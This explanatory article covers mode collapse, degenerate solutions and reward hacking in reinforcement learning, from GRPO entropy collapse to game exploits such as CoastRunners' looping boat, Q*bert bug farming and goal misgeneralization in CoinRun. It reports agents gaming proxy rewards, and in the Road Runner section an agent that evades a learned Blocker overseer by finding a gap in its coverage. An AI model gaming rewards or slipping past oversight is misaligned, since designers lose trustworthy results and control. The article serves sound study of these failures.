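# Mode collapse and degenerate solutions in reinforcement learning policies

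## What are mode collapse and degenerate solutions?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries actions and receives scores for them, and a training procedure makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games and control simulated robots, and AI companies now use it as a late stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

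*Mode collapse* happens when training concentrates a program's behaviour on one or a few options, even though others are as good or nearly as good. A *degenerate solution* is a behaviour that training settles on even though it is useless for the intended task, whether or not it scores well. For example, a boat in the racing game CoastRunners circled for points instead of finishing the race, which is a degenerate solution with a high score. A simulated walker that stands still because all its early steps ended in falls would be one with a low score.

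### The training loop

For example, a program called an agent might start in a maze at a junction of four corridors, each leading to its own exit. At every step the agent is in some state (here, its position) and takes an action, such as moving north. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the junction until the agent gets out or time runs out. Rewards are numbers the agent receives along the way, such as 1 for reaching an exit and 0 for everything else.

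The *return* of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the agent's goal as the largest possible average of

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an exit five steps away adds 0.59 to the return; with γ = 0.99 it adds 0.95. A low discount factor therefore favours small rewards close by over large ones further off.

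The reward that designers choose is usually a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for their real aim. *Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward in a way that does not serve that aim.

To turn returns into learning, most of the methods in this field use a policy gradient. The training procedure samples a batch of rollouts and works out an *advantage* for each action or rollout: how much better it did than the policy's average in the same situation. It then raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to its advantage, and lowers it where the advantage is negative. In symbols,

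∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the expected return, θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s at step t, Aₜ is the advantage, and E is an average over rollouts.

Two properties of this formula matter for all the failures that follow. First, only relative performance counts, so a return of 0.5 makes an action more likely when the average is 0.2 and less likely when it is 0.8. Second, the average covers only rollouts from the current policy, so an excellent action that the policy never takes contributes nothing to the update.

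### Entropy and KL divergence

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

H = −Σ π(a) · log π(a)

Suppose the agent at the junction picks each of the four corridors 25% of the time. The entropy of its choice is log 4, or 1.39 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If after training it picks the east corridor 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, the entropy falls to 0.17 nats. The entropy would be zero if it always picked the same corridor.

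A number like this depends on what one counts. An agent could take a different path down the east corridor each time, with high entropy in its individual steps, and still never use another exit. For the maze, counting exits is therefore more informative than looking at individual steps. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) also looks at outcomes, meaning where rollouts end, rather than the steps along the way.

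*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

The narrowed junction policy is 1.22 nats from the even one. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two policies gives 2.08 nats.

KL divergence matters mostly for language models. A maze agent usually starts from random settings, but a language model is already fluent before reinforcement learning, and designers want to preserve that fluency. So they keep a copy of the model from before this training, called the *reference model*, and subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference model. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

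The penalty can be very small. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give 0.001 as a commonly used β. At that setting, the penalty for moving from an even split across four corridors to 97% on one is about 0.001, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching an exit. They also argue that under common settings, the policy that scores best with the penalty included is often narrow itself.

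### The same loop for a language model

The loop is shorter for a language model. In Lambert's description, the state is a prompt, the whole answer counts as a single action, one reward arrives at the end, and designers usually drop the discounting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that reward comes from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on code. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

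The method that recurs most often with RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or *GRPO*. It samples a group of K answers to one prompt and scores each against the rest of its group:

A = ( r − mean(r₁, …, r_K) ) / std(r₁, …, r_K)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group differ. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, no answer differs from the mean and the group has nothing to teach.

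Entropy can fall fast under this procedure. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mid-sized mathematics model, with GRPO and tracked the entropy of its next-token choices, averaged over all positions. Entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within the first 50 training steps and then fell nearly to zero. They describe such a policy as "prematurely deterministic", meaning that it has mostly stopped trying alternatives while there is still something to learn.

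### Where the name comes from

In statistics, a mode is a peak of a probability distribution, where samples cluster. The phrase "mode collapse" comes from image generation, not from reinforcement learning. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the GAN, a design in which two neural networks compete. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given image is real. In theory, with enough capacity, the generator ends up reproducing the full variety of the data. But they also warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different random inputs to the same output.

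Mode collapse became the usual name because, as *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains, the data have many modes and the generator's output covers only some. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed this clearly with data points in eight clusters arranged in a circle. An ordinary GAN never spread its output over all eight clusters. It put nearly all of its output on one cluster, then moved to another, and kept cycling. They explain that the generator does best against a fixed discriminator by putting all its output on the single point that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, and the generator moves to another.

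Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes total collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. In partial collapse, the generator might make many pictures of the same dog.

The term "mode collapse" came to be applied to policies through imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) drew the analogy between imitation and GANs and built a training method on it. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and its output serves as the agent's reward. *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (Wang, Merel and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that this method shares the GAN's weakness, in that the policy learns only a subset of the behaviours in the demonstrations. These behaviours "can be viewed as modes of a distribution". The paper's test cases included simulated walkers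 with a variety of gaits to copy.

Sinha and colleagues use "mode collapse" for policies that settle on a narrow subset of equally or nearly equally rewarded rollouts, in a setting with no discriminator and nothing to imitate. This is the relevant sense here, and it differs from the original GAN sense in two ways. A GAN has a dataset, so an observer can check which parts of it are missing from the output, whereas only the score can show which of a policy's missing behaviours were good. A GAN's discriminator also adapts to the generator's output, which can push the generator from one mode to another. A fixed reward doesn't adapt, so a collapsed policy tends to stay where it is.

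The term is used even more loosely for language models. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* defines it as a large rise in a model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its output. By that measure, it finds more collapse in text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model fine-tuned on highly rated samples, than in models trained with RLHF. Narrow output therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the collapse.

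### One maze, three failures

To encourage movement, the maze's designers might place a coin worth 0.1 beside the junction and let it reappear every second step. With rollouts of up to 100 steps and γ = 0.99, circling the coin until time runs out returns about 3.2, while walking straight to an exit five steps away returns 0.95. The fault lies in the reward, because an agent that circles has learned what the reward specified, and better learning would only make it circle more reliably.

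Now suppose there is no coin and the agent loses 0.1 for every collision with a wall. An untrained agent hits walls twenty times in a typical rollout and hardly ever gets out, so its average score is around −2. Standing still scores 0, which gives it a large positive advantage, and the policy gradient makes it more and more likely until the agent no longer moves at all. An agent that walked out without touching a wall would score higher than one that stands still, so the reward function doesn't cause the problem this time. Learning has got stuck on a poor behaviour because everything else the agent tried did worse.

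A third version has no coins or penalties, and all four exits are equally near and each give a reward of 1. After training, the agent leaves by the east exit in 97 of 100 rollouts. Those rollouts all succeed fully, so the policy isn't degenerate. But it now rarely uses the other three exits, and the average score doesn't show this. Sinha and colleagues ran a very similar experiment on a two-dimensional grid with four equally high-reward regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even though training included an entropy bonus.

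The loss of diversity does no harm until somebody blocks the east exit or the task needs several answers. For example, a chemist who uses a policy to propose molecules wants many different candidates, because most of them will fail for reasons the reward does not measure.

Comparing how the learned behaviour and the intended behaviour score under the proxy reward distinguishes the cases. If the learned behaviour scores higher, the problem is the reward. If it scores lower, learning got stuck. If the agent does what the designers wanted but has dropped other ways of doing it that score the same, training has discarded good alternatives. The diagnosis matters because a fix for one problem doesn't work for the others. More random exploration would help the agent that stands still, but it would lead the agent that circles the coin to find it sooner. Removing the coin fixes the circling, but the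 agent with four equal exits has no misplaced coin to remove, and increasing the reward equally for all four exits would give it no reason to prefer the three it neglects. A reward that depends on the policy's own behaviour can help in that case. When Sinha and colleagues gave larger rewards for end points that the policy seldom reached, the trained policy covered all four regions of their grid.

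A policy should narrow when one action is clearly best. Lambert illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat that earns a reward whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. In a cold room, the right action is to turn the heater on, and a policy that still did so only half the time would be a bad one. Similarly, a model asked for the capital of France should give the same answer every time. Low entropy counts as mode collapse only if the abandoned options were about as good as the one that remains, which can be hard to establish on a real task because the policy no longer tries them.

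The failures also reinforce one another. With the coin back in place and γ set to 0.9, circling is worth 0.53 and an exit five steps away is worth 0.59, so leaving earns more than circling even when the coin is counted. But an untrained agent usually finds the coin within a move or two and only occasionally reaches an exit. Circling beats the early average and becomes more likely, and soon the agent turns towards the coin 97% of the time. With GRPO and groups of eight rollouts, all eight then go the same way in 78% of groups. If they all circle, they all score the same, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from those groups. In the remaining groups, a rollout that turns away from the coin still has to reach the end of a corridor that the agent has hardly ever walked. Even if the designers removed the coin at this point, the policy would still seldom go anywhere else.

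## What strange strategies have agents found in games?

Many of the best-known degenerate solutions come from games, since a game supplies a score to train on and anyone can watch the replay. Published cases go back to the 1990s, and the odd behaviour has several causes. Some agents found points they could collect repeatedly, and others found a bug in the game's code. In another group of cases, the reward was correct but the training levels were too similar.

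### Points that come back

The maze agent that circles a coin is a made-up example, but an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners did much the same thing. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but it gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. Its boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it averaged 20% more points than human players, and more than a boat can earn by completing the course normally.

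OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games because it assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the agent was better than people at boat racing.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. It gained reward on the half of each lap that took it towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

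*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes two more cases from Atari games, in agents trained with an evolution strategy instead of a policy gradient. In each round, the method makes 798 copies of a network with small random changes, plays one game with each copy, and moves the network towards a weighted average of the 50 best scorers. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that makes the player invincible, then went to where enemies appear to collect points for each new one. It could not detect when the invincibility ran out. In Q\*bert, where the player hops between platforms to complete a level, the agent gathered some points and then stopped trying to finish. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy earned it a new one, and it kept repeating the cycle.

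*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, gives a second account of the Q\*bert loop. In this version, a known bug keeps the game from counting the jump as a lost life. The difference affects the diagnosis. If the agent earns enough points to regain the life, the game works as its makers wrote it, and the problem is using its score as the reward. If the game fails to count the death, someone could fix the bug and keep the score as the reward.

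Dying also raised an agent's score in the Atari game Road Runner, where the player is a bird that earns points for eating birdseed and for knocking out the Coyote that chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes this "Score Exploit", which it credits to earlier work. The agent dies at a precise moment on Level 1, and the game makes it repeat part of that level. It earns more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The paper calls the exploit a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the behaviour lower the score although some very different behaviour would raise it. The bird would presumably have scored more by learning to play the later levels, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which had found the higher-scoring strategy.

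Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent every death on Level 1. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched the game and blocked fatal moves. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked move, larger than anything it could earn in a game. With an early version of the Blocker, deaths stayed rare for about 16 million frames and then rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent was moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting for the Coyote. That position looks unlike any other in the game, which is presumably why the Blocker missed it.

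The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight, but did not reach zero. Blocking one way of dying did not remove the incentive to die, so the agent could still gain points by exploiting any gap in the Blocker's coverage.

### Faults in games and simulators

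The other Q\*bert strategy that Chrabaszcz and colleagues found clearly depends on a bug. The agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For a reason the researchers could not identify, the game did not advance to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the agent collected close to a million points before time ran out. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best score was around 24,000, and the game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. Even the original developers, who had worked on a different version of the game, did not know about the bug.

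The exploit was unreliable, though. Chrabaszcz and colleagues played 30 games with the same network, varying only the first moments of each, and 22 ended with a low score. This unreliability is hard to see in average scores. The best of their three training runs on Q\*bert averaged 263,242 points with a spread of 433,050, which is consistent with a few very high scores among many ordinary ones. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

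In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders' reward was 1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers' reward was the reverse. Neither reward included a term for using boxes or ramps. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes, which they could lock in place. The seekers later learned to use ramps to climb into the shelters, and the hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could move.

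The researchers expected the contest to end at that point. But after 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. The simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grip it and carry it along. The hiders responded by locking every box before building.

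Whether box surfing is a degenerate solution is debatable. The seekers got into the shelter and saw the hiders, which is the point of the game. The strategy is useless only to someone who wants skills that would work with real boxes. Baker and colleagues count it among six stages of increasingly sophisticated strategy, but they also list it with the agents' exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment. In another of those exploits, hiders left the play area behind a shield of boxes. The researchers report no separate score for surfing, and they warn that a new skill need not raise a team's reward. For example, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all.

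Lehman and colleagues collected many stories about simulated bodies. In 1994 Karl Sims was evolving creatures made of blocks and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but they became tall and rigid and fell over, some adding a somersault for extra distance. The physics was correct, and the problem was what Sims measured. He fixed it by giving each creature time to settle before the measurement began. When he evolved creatures to swim, the physics was also at fault, because his simulator accumulated small errors during fast motion. Creatures that quickly twitched small body parts gained free energy from those errors and shot through the water.

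Nick Cheney and his collaborators had a similar problem when evolving soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator calculated the physics in coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator pushed them back up to correct the overlap, and these pushes let the robots vibrate across the floor. The team raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

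The collection also describes NERO, a 2005 game in which robots evolve as people play. Its makers encouraged players to put up walls so that the robots would learn to go around them. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and carried them straight up the walls. Another story in the collection comes from a 1997 student tournament in five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One evolved program won many matches without learning anything about lining up five pieces. It opened with a move extremely far away, and the opposing programs enlarged their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

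### Putting off a loss

In 2013 Tom Murphy published a program that plays Nintendo games, and its attempt at Tetris is a standard example in discussions of reward hacking. The program relies on search rather than a trained policy. It uses a recording of a person playing to identify numbers in the console's memory that tend to go up, then searches for button presses that raise them. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, and just before the last piece would have ended the game, it paused and left the game paused because every other move led to a loss.

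Whether a reward favors prolonging or ending a game can matter more than the game's own points. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score in some Atari games, such as Breakout, without any information about the score. With negative rewards, the agent instead does best by ending the game as quickly as possible. For example, if the reward for every step is -0.1, dying on the first step gives a total of -0.1, while a careful attempt of 100 steps gives -10, unless the reward for success is large enough to make up the difference.

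Programs evolved by Charles Ofria avoided a penalty in a more elaborate way, according to his story in the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Ofria was evolving small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from copying themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always presented the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying whenever those inputs appeared. When Ofria randomised the inputs, programs evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck and copied themselves faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

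### Rewards for surprise

Some games give points so rarely that an agent trained on the score alone has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore sometimes add a *curiosity reward*, which pays the agent for seeing things it could not predict. In the version that Burda and colleagues studied, a second network predicts what the agent will see next, and the reward is the size of its error:

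r = ‖ f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

Here xₜ is the image at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, φ is a network that condenses an image into a shorter list of numbers, and f is the prediction of that list. As the predictions for a familiar place improve, the reward there shrinks, and the agent gets more reward by going somewhere new.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and looked at the games' own scores only afterwards. With one kind of learned φ, the agents scored more points than a player acting at random in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, hitting bricks produces more and more complicated patterns, so an agent that seeks unpredictable images also scores points. Losing all its lives brings back the original wall of bricks, which the agent has seen many times, so it also learns to stay alive.

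The weakness is that two things make an event hard to predict. The agent may not have learned enough yet, or the event may be random. For a squared error the two parts simply add up:

average error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets reward both from what it hasn't yet learned and from randomness it can't predict. Learning reduces only the first. A television that shows random pictures therefore keeps producing reward for as long as the agent watches it, however good the predictions become. This is called the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested it in a three-dimensional maze with a television whose pictures the agent could change. The television slowed learning drastically, but agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal. The common claim that the agent sits in front of the screen forever overstates this result.

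The agent's control of the television mattered because it defeats one defence against the problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), researchers have known of the problem since 1991, and one defence is to build φ so that it keeps only what the agent's actions can affect. This filters out a television that flickers on its own, but not one whose picture the agent changes with a remote control. An older proposal rewards the agent when its prediction error falls, rather than for the error itself, so a truly random screen gives no reward because the error never falls.

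Another option is to count visits and reward agents for reaching rarely visited states. This avoids the noisy-television problem in small grid worlds but becomes impractical when almost every state is unique. Baker and colleagues had a related problem with count-based rewards in their hide-and-seek arena. Agents moved around and pushed boxes most when the count included only the boxes' positions. When it also included details such as rotation and velocity, agents and boxes moved much less, presumably because tiny changes already counted as new.

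### A correct reward and narrow levels

CoinRun differs from the cases so far, in which the score or the game had a flaw, or the agent had failed to learn a better strategy. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced this simple platform game, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin, which is also what the designers want the agent to do.

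Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. Once the agents reached the coin reliably, the researchers tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that in new surroundings the agent keeps its abilities but acts as if it had a different goal. During training, running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward, so nothing favoured one over the other.

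The problem is hard to see from the raw success rate. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. But a baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent gets the coin just by passing it, got it in 55.50%. The paper attributes the remaining 3.63 percentage points to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, and reports that when the agent missed a coin, it kept going.

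More varied training levels help a great deal in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. Small variations helped less in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the top right corner, and it still headed for that corner when they moved the cheese. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

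Cues other than location also misled agents in two of their other games. When an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training rewards were consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape. In the other game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys were worthless, and with discounting, the delay lowered the agent's return.

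The CoinRun agent, like the maze agent that always leaves by the east exit, settled on one of several equally rewarded behaviours. This caused no problems until someone moved the coin.

### How common are these strategies?

These cases don't show how often agents find strange strategies, because people collected them for being striking. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened, and the paper suggests a survey of practitioners as future work. OpenAI's post describes one agent in one game and doesn't give the number of training runs that ended in the lagoon. The Q\*bert figure of 22 low scores in 30 games measures only how reliably one trained network could trigger a bug, so it doesn't show how often training finds bugs.

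The published record may also leave out many cases. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers who run into an exploit usually fix it, repeat the experiment and report only the final version. The exploits that do become known tend to be easy to see, like the boat that circled a lagoon while on fire. If the boat had only taken a short detour for extra targets and still finished the race, it might never have drawn attention.

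## Why can the highest-scoring strategy be useless?

When the reward favours a useless strategy, as it did for OpenAI's boat in CoastRunners, better training only makes the agent more likely to find that strategy. Designers have to change the reward or limit how far the agent can pursue that reward to prevent this.

### A race with a loop

Suppose a boat earns 50 points for crossing a finish line at step 20, which ends the rollout. It can also stay on the course and circle past a target that pays 3 points every 10 steps for ever. With discount factor γ, the two strategies are worth

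finishing: 50·γ²⁰

looping: 3·γ¹⁰ + 3·γ²⁰ + 3·γ³⁰ + … = 3·γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

| Discount factor | Finishing | Looping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.995 | 45.2 | 58.4 |
| 0.999 | 49.0 | 298.4 |

Designers often raise the discount factor so that an agent takes later consequences into account. Here, raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 makes the useless strategy optimal. (Looping also wins below about 0.76, because 3 points at step 10 are then worth more than 50 points at step 20.)

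With a discount factor of 0.995, circling once before finishing raises the agent's return from 45.2 to 45.9. After that lap, the agent faces the same choice again, so it never finishes.

Small repairs can fail. Raising the prize for finishing to 65 points makes finishing optimal at a discount factor of 0.995, but at 0.999 the prize would have to exceed 304. A limit of 160 steps caps the points from circling at 48, which is less than the original prize. But an agent that doesn't discount would then circle 14 times and finish just as time ran out, for a total of 92. Removing the points for the target would solve the problem, though the designers would first have to know that the loop existed.

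### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Designers often add points like these on purpose, as small rewards for progress through a long task. This is called *reward shaping*, and it went wrong for the bicycle that circled its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), simplify that case to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Every move loses 1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. If each move towards the goal earns an extra 3 points, a step forward is worth +2, while a step back still loses 1. The rider therefore gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, so without discounting its highest-scoring strategy is to repeat this forever and never reach the goal.

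The slides present a solution from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus is just the change in potential. Around a loop through states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ and back to s₁, the bonuses add up to

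[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(sₙ)] = 0

Around a loop, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total bonus is zero. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward earns a bonus of 3 and a step back loses 3, so going forward and back loses 2 points overall, the same as without shaping.

The same cancellation works with discounting. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the shaped return of a rollout from state s₀ to state s_T as

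G′ = G + γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where G is the original return. If the rollout goes on for ever and the potentials are bounded, the middle term shrinks to zero. For tasks that end, designers can set the potential of the final states to zero. In both cases, shaping only subtracts Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts there, so the policies keep their original ranking. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policies stay the best. They also showed that any other kind of bonus based on moves between states can change the best policy in some environment.

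Potential-based shaping prevents the bonus from creating a new fault, but it can't fix a fault already in the original reward. In the boat race at a discount factor of 0.995, looping earns about 13 points more than finishing. A potential based on progress along the course would lower both returns by the same amount and leave that gap unchanged. The designers could give the finish line a potential of 20, which would add about 18 points to the return from finishing and make finishing optimal. But this breaks the rule about final states and has much the same effect as raising the prize to 70.

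The guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods whose extra rewards or guidance change as the agent learns, and examines when such guarantees still hold.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

People often describe problems of this kind using *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes a common wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

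Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a formal definition. They compare the proxy reward with a *true reward*, which measures what the designers actually want. The two are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's average return. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and no improvement in the proxy can ever make the true result worse.

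"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen, because no set of rooms earns more proxy reward than another set while being worth less to the owner.

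The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 10% of the time and otherwise does nothing earns an average of 0.1 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. Switching from the second robot to the first raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every environment they consider. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

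J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s and F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy does so. Because designers can vary a random policy slightly in any direction, two such sums that never disagree must rank all policies alike. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't avoid the result, and neither does considering only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

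For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the conditions. For example, if there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy can only agree with that ranking, reverse it or score them equally. The 2026 paper also extends the negative result to agents trained inside a learned model of the world, and finds no matching guarantee for finite lists there.

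Skalse and colleagues say their definition of unhackability is "arguably too strict", because it counts a pair of policies even if training would never reach one of them. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but a policy that did so would make the dishwashing reward hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only the reference policy and the best policy under a proxy corrected by feedback. Under its assumptions, the corrected proxy is unhackable on that pair.

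### Sudden failures in more capable agents

An agent won't necessarily hack a reward that can be hacked. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how often agents do this and whether more capable agents do it more. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the neural network, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand depending on the task.

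In five of the nine cases, optimising the proxy lowered the true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden. The researchers call these sudden changes *phase transitions*. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a side road. The designers wanted to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the side road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway could drive faster, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

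Anyone who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen the proxy and the true reward rise together, so Pan and colleagues warn against predicting how stronger agents will behave from trends in weaker ones.

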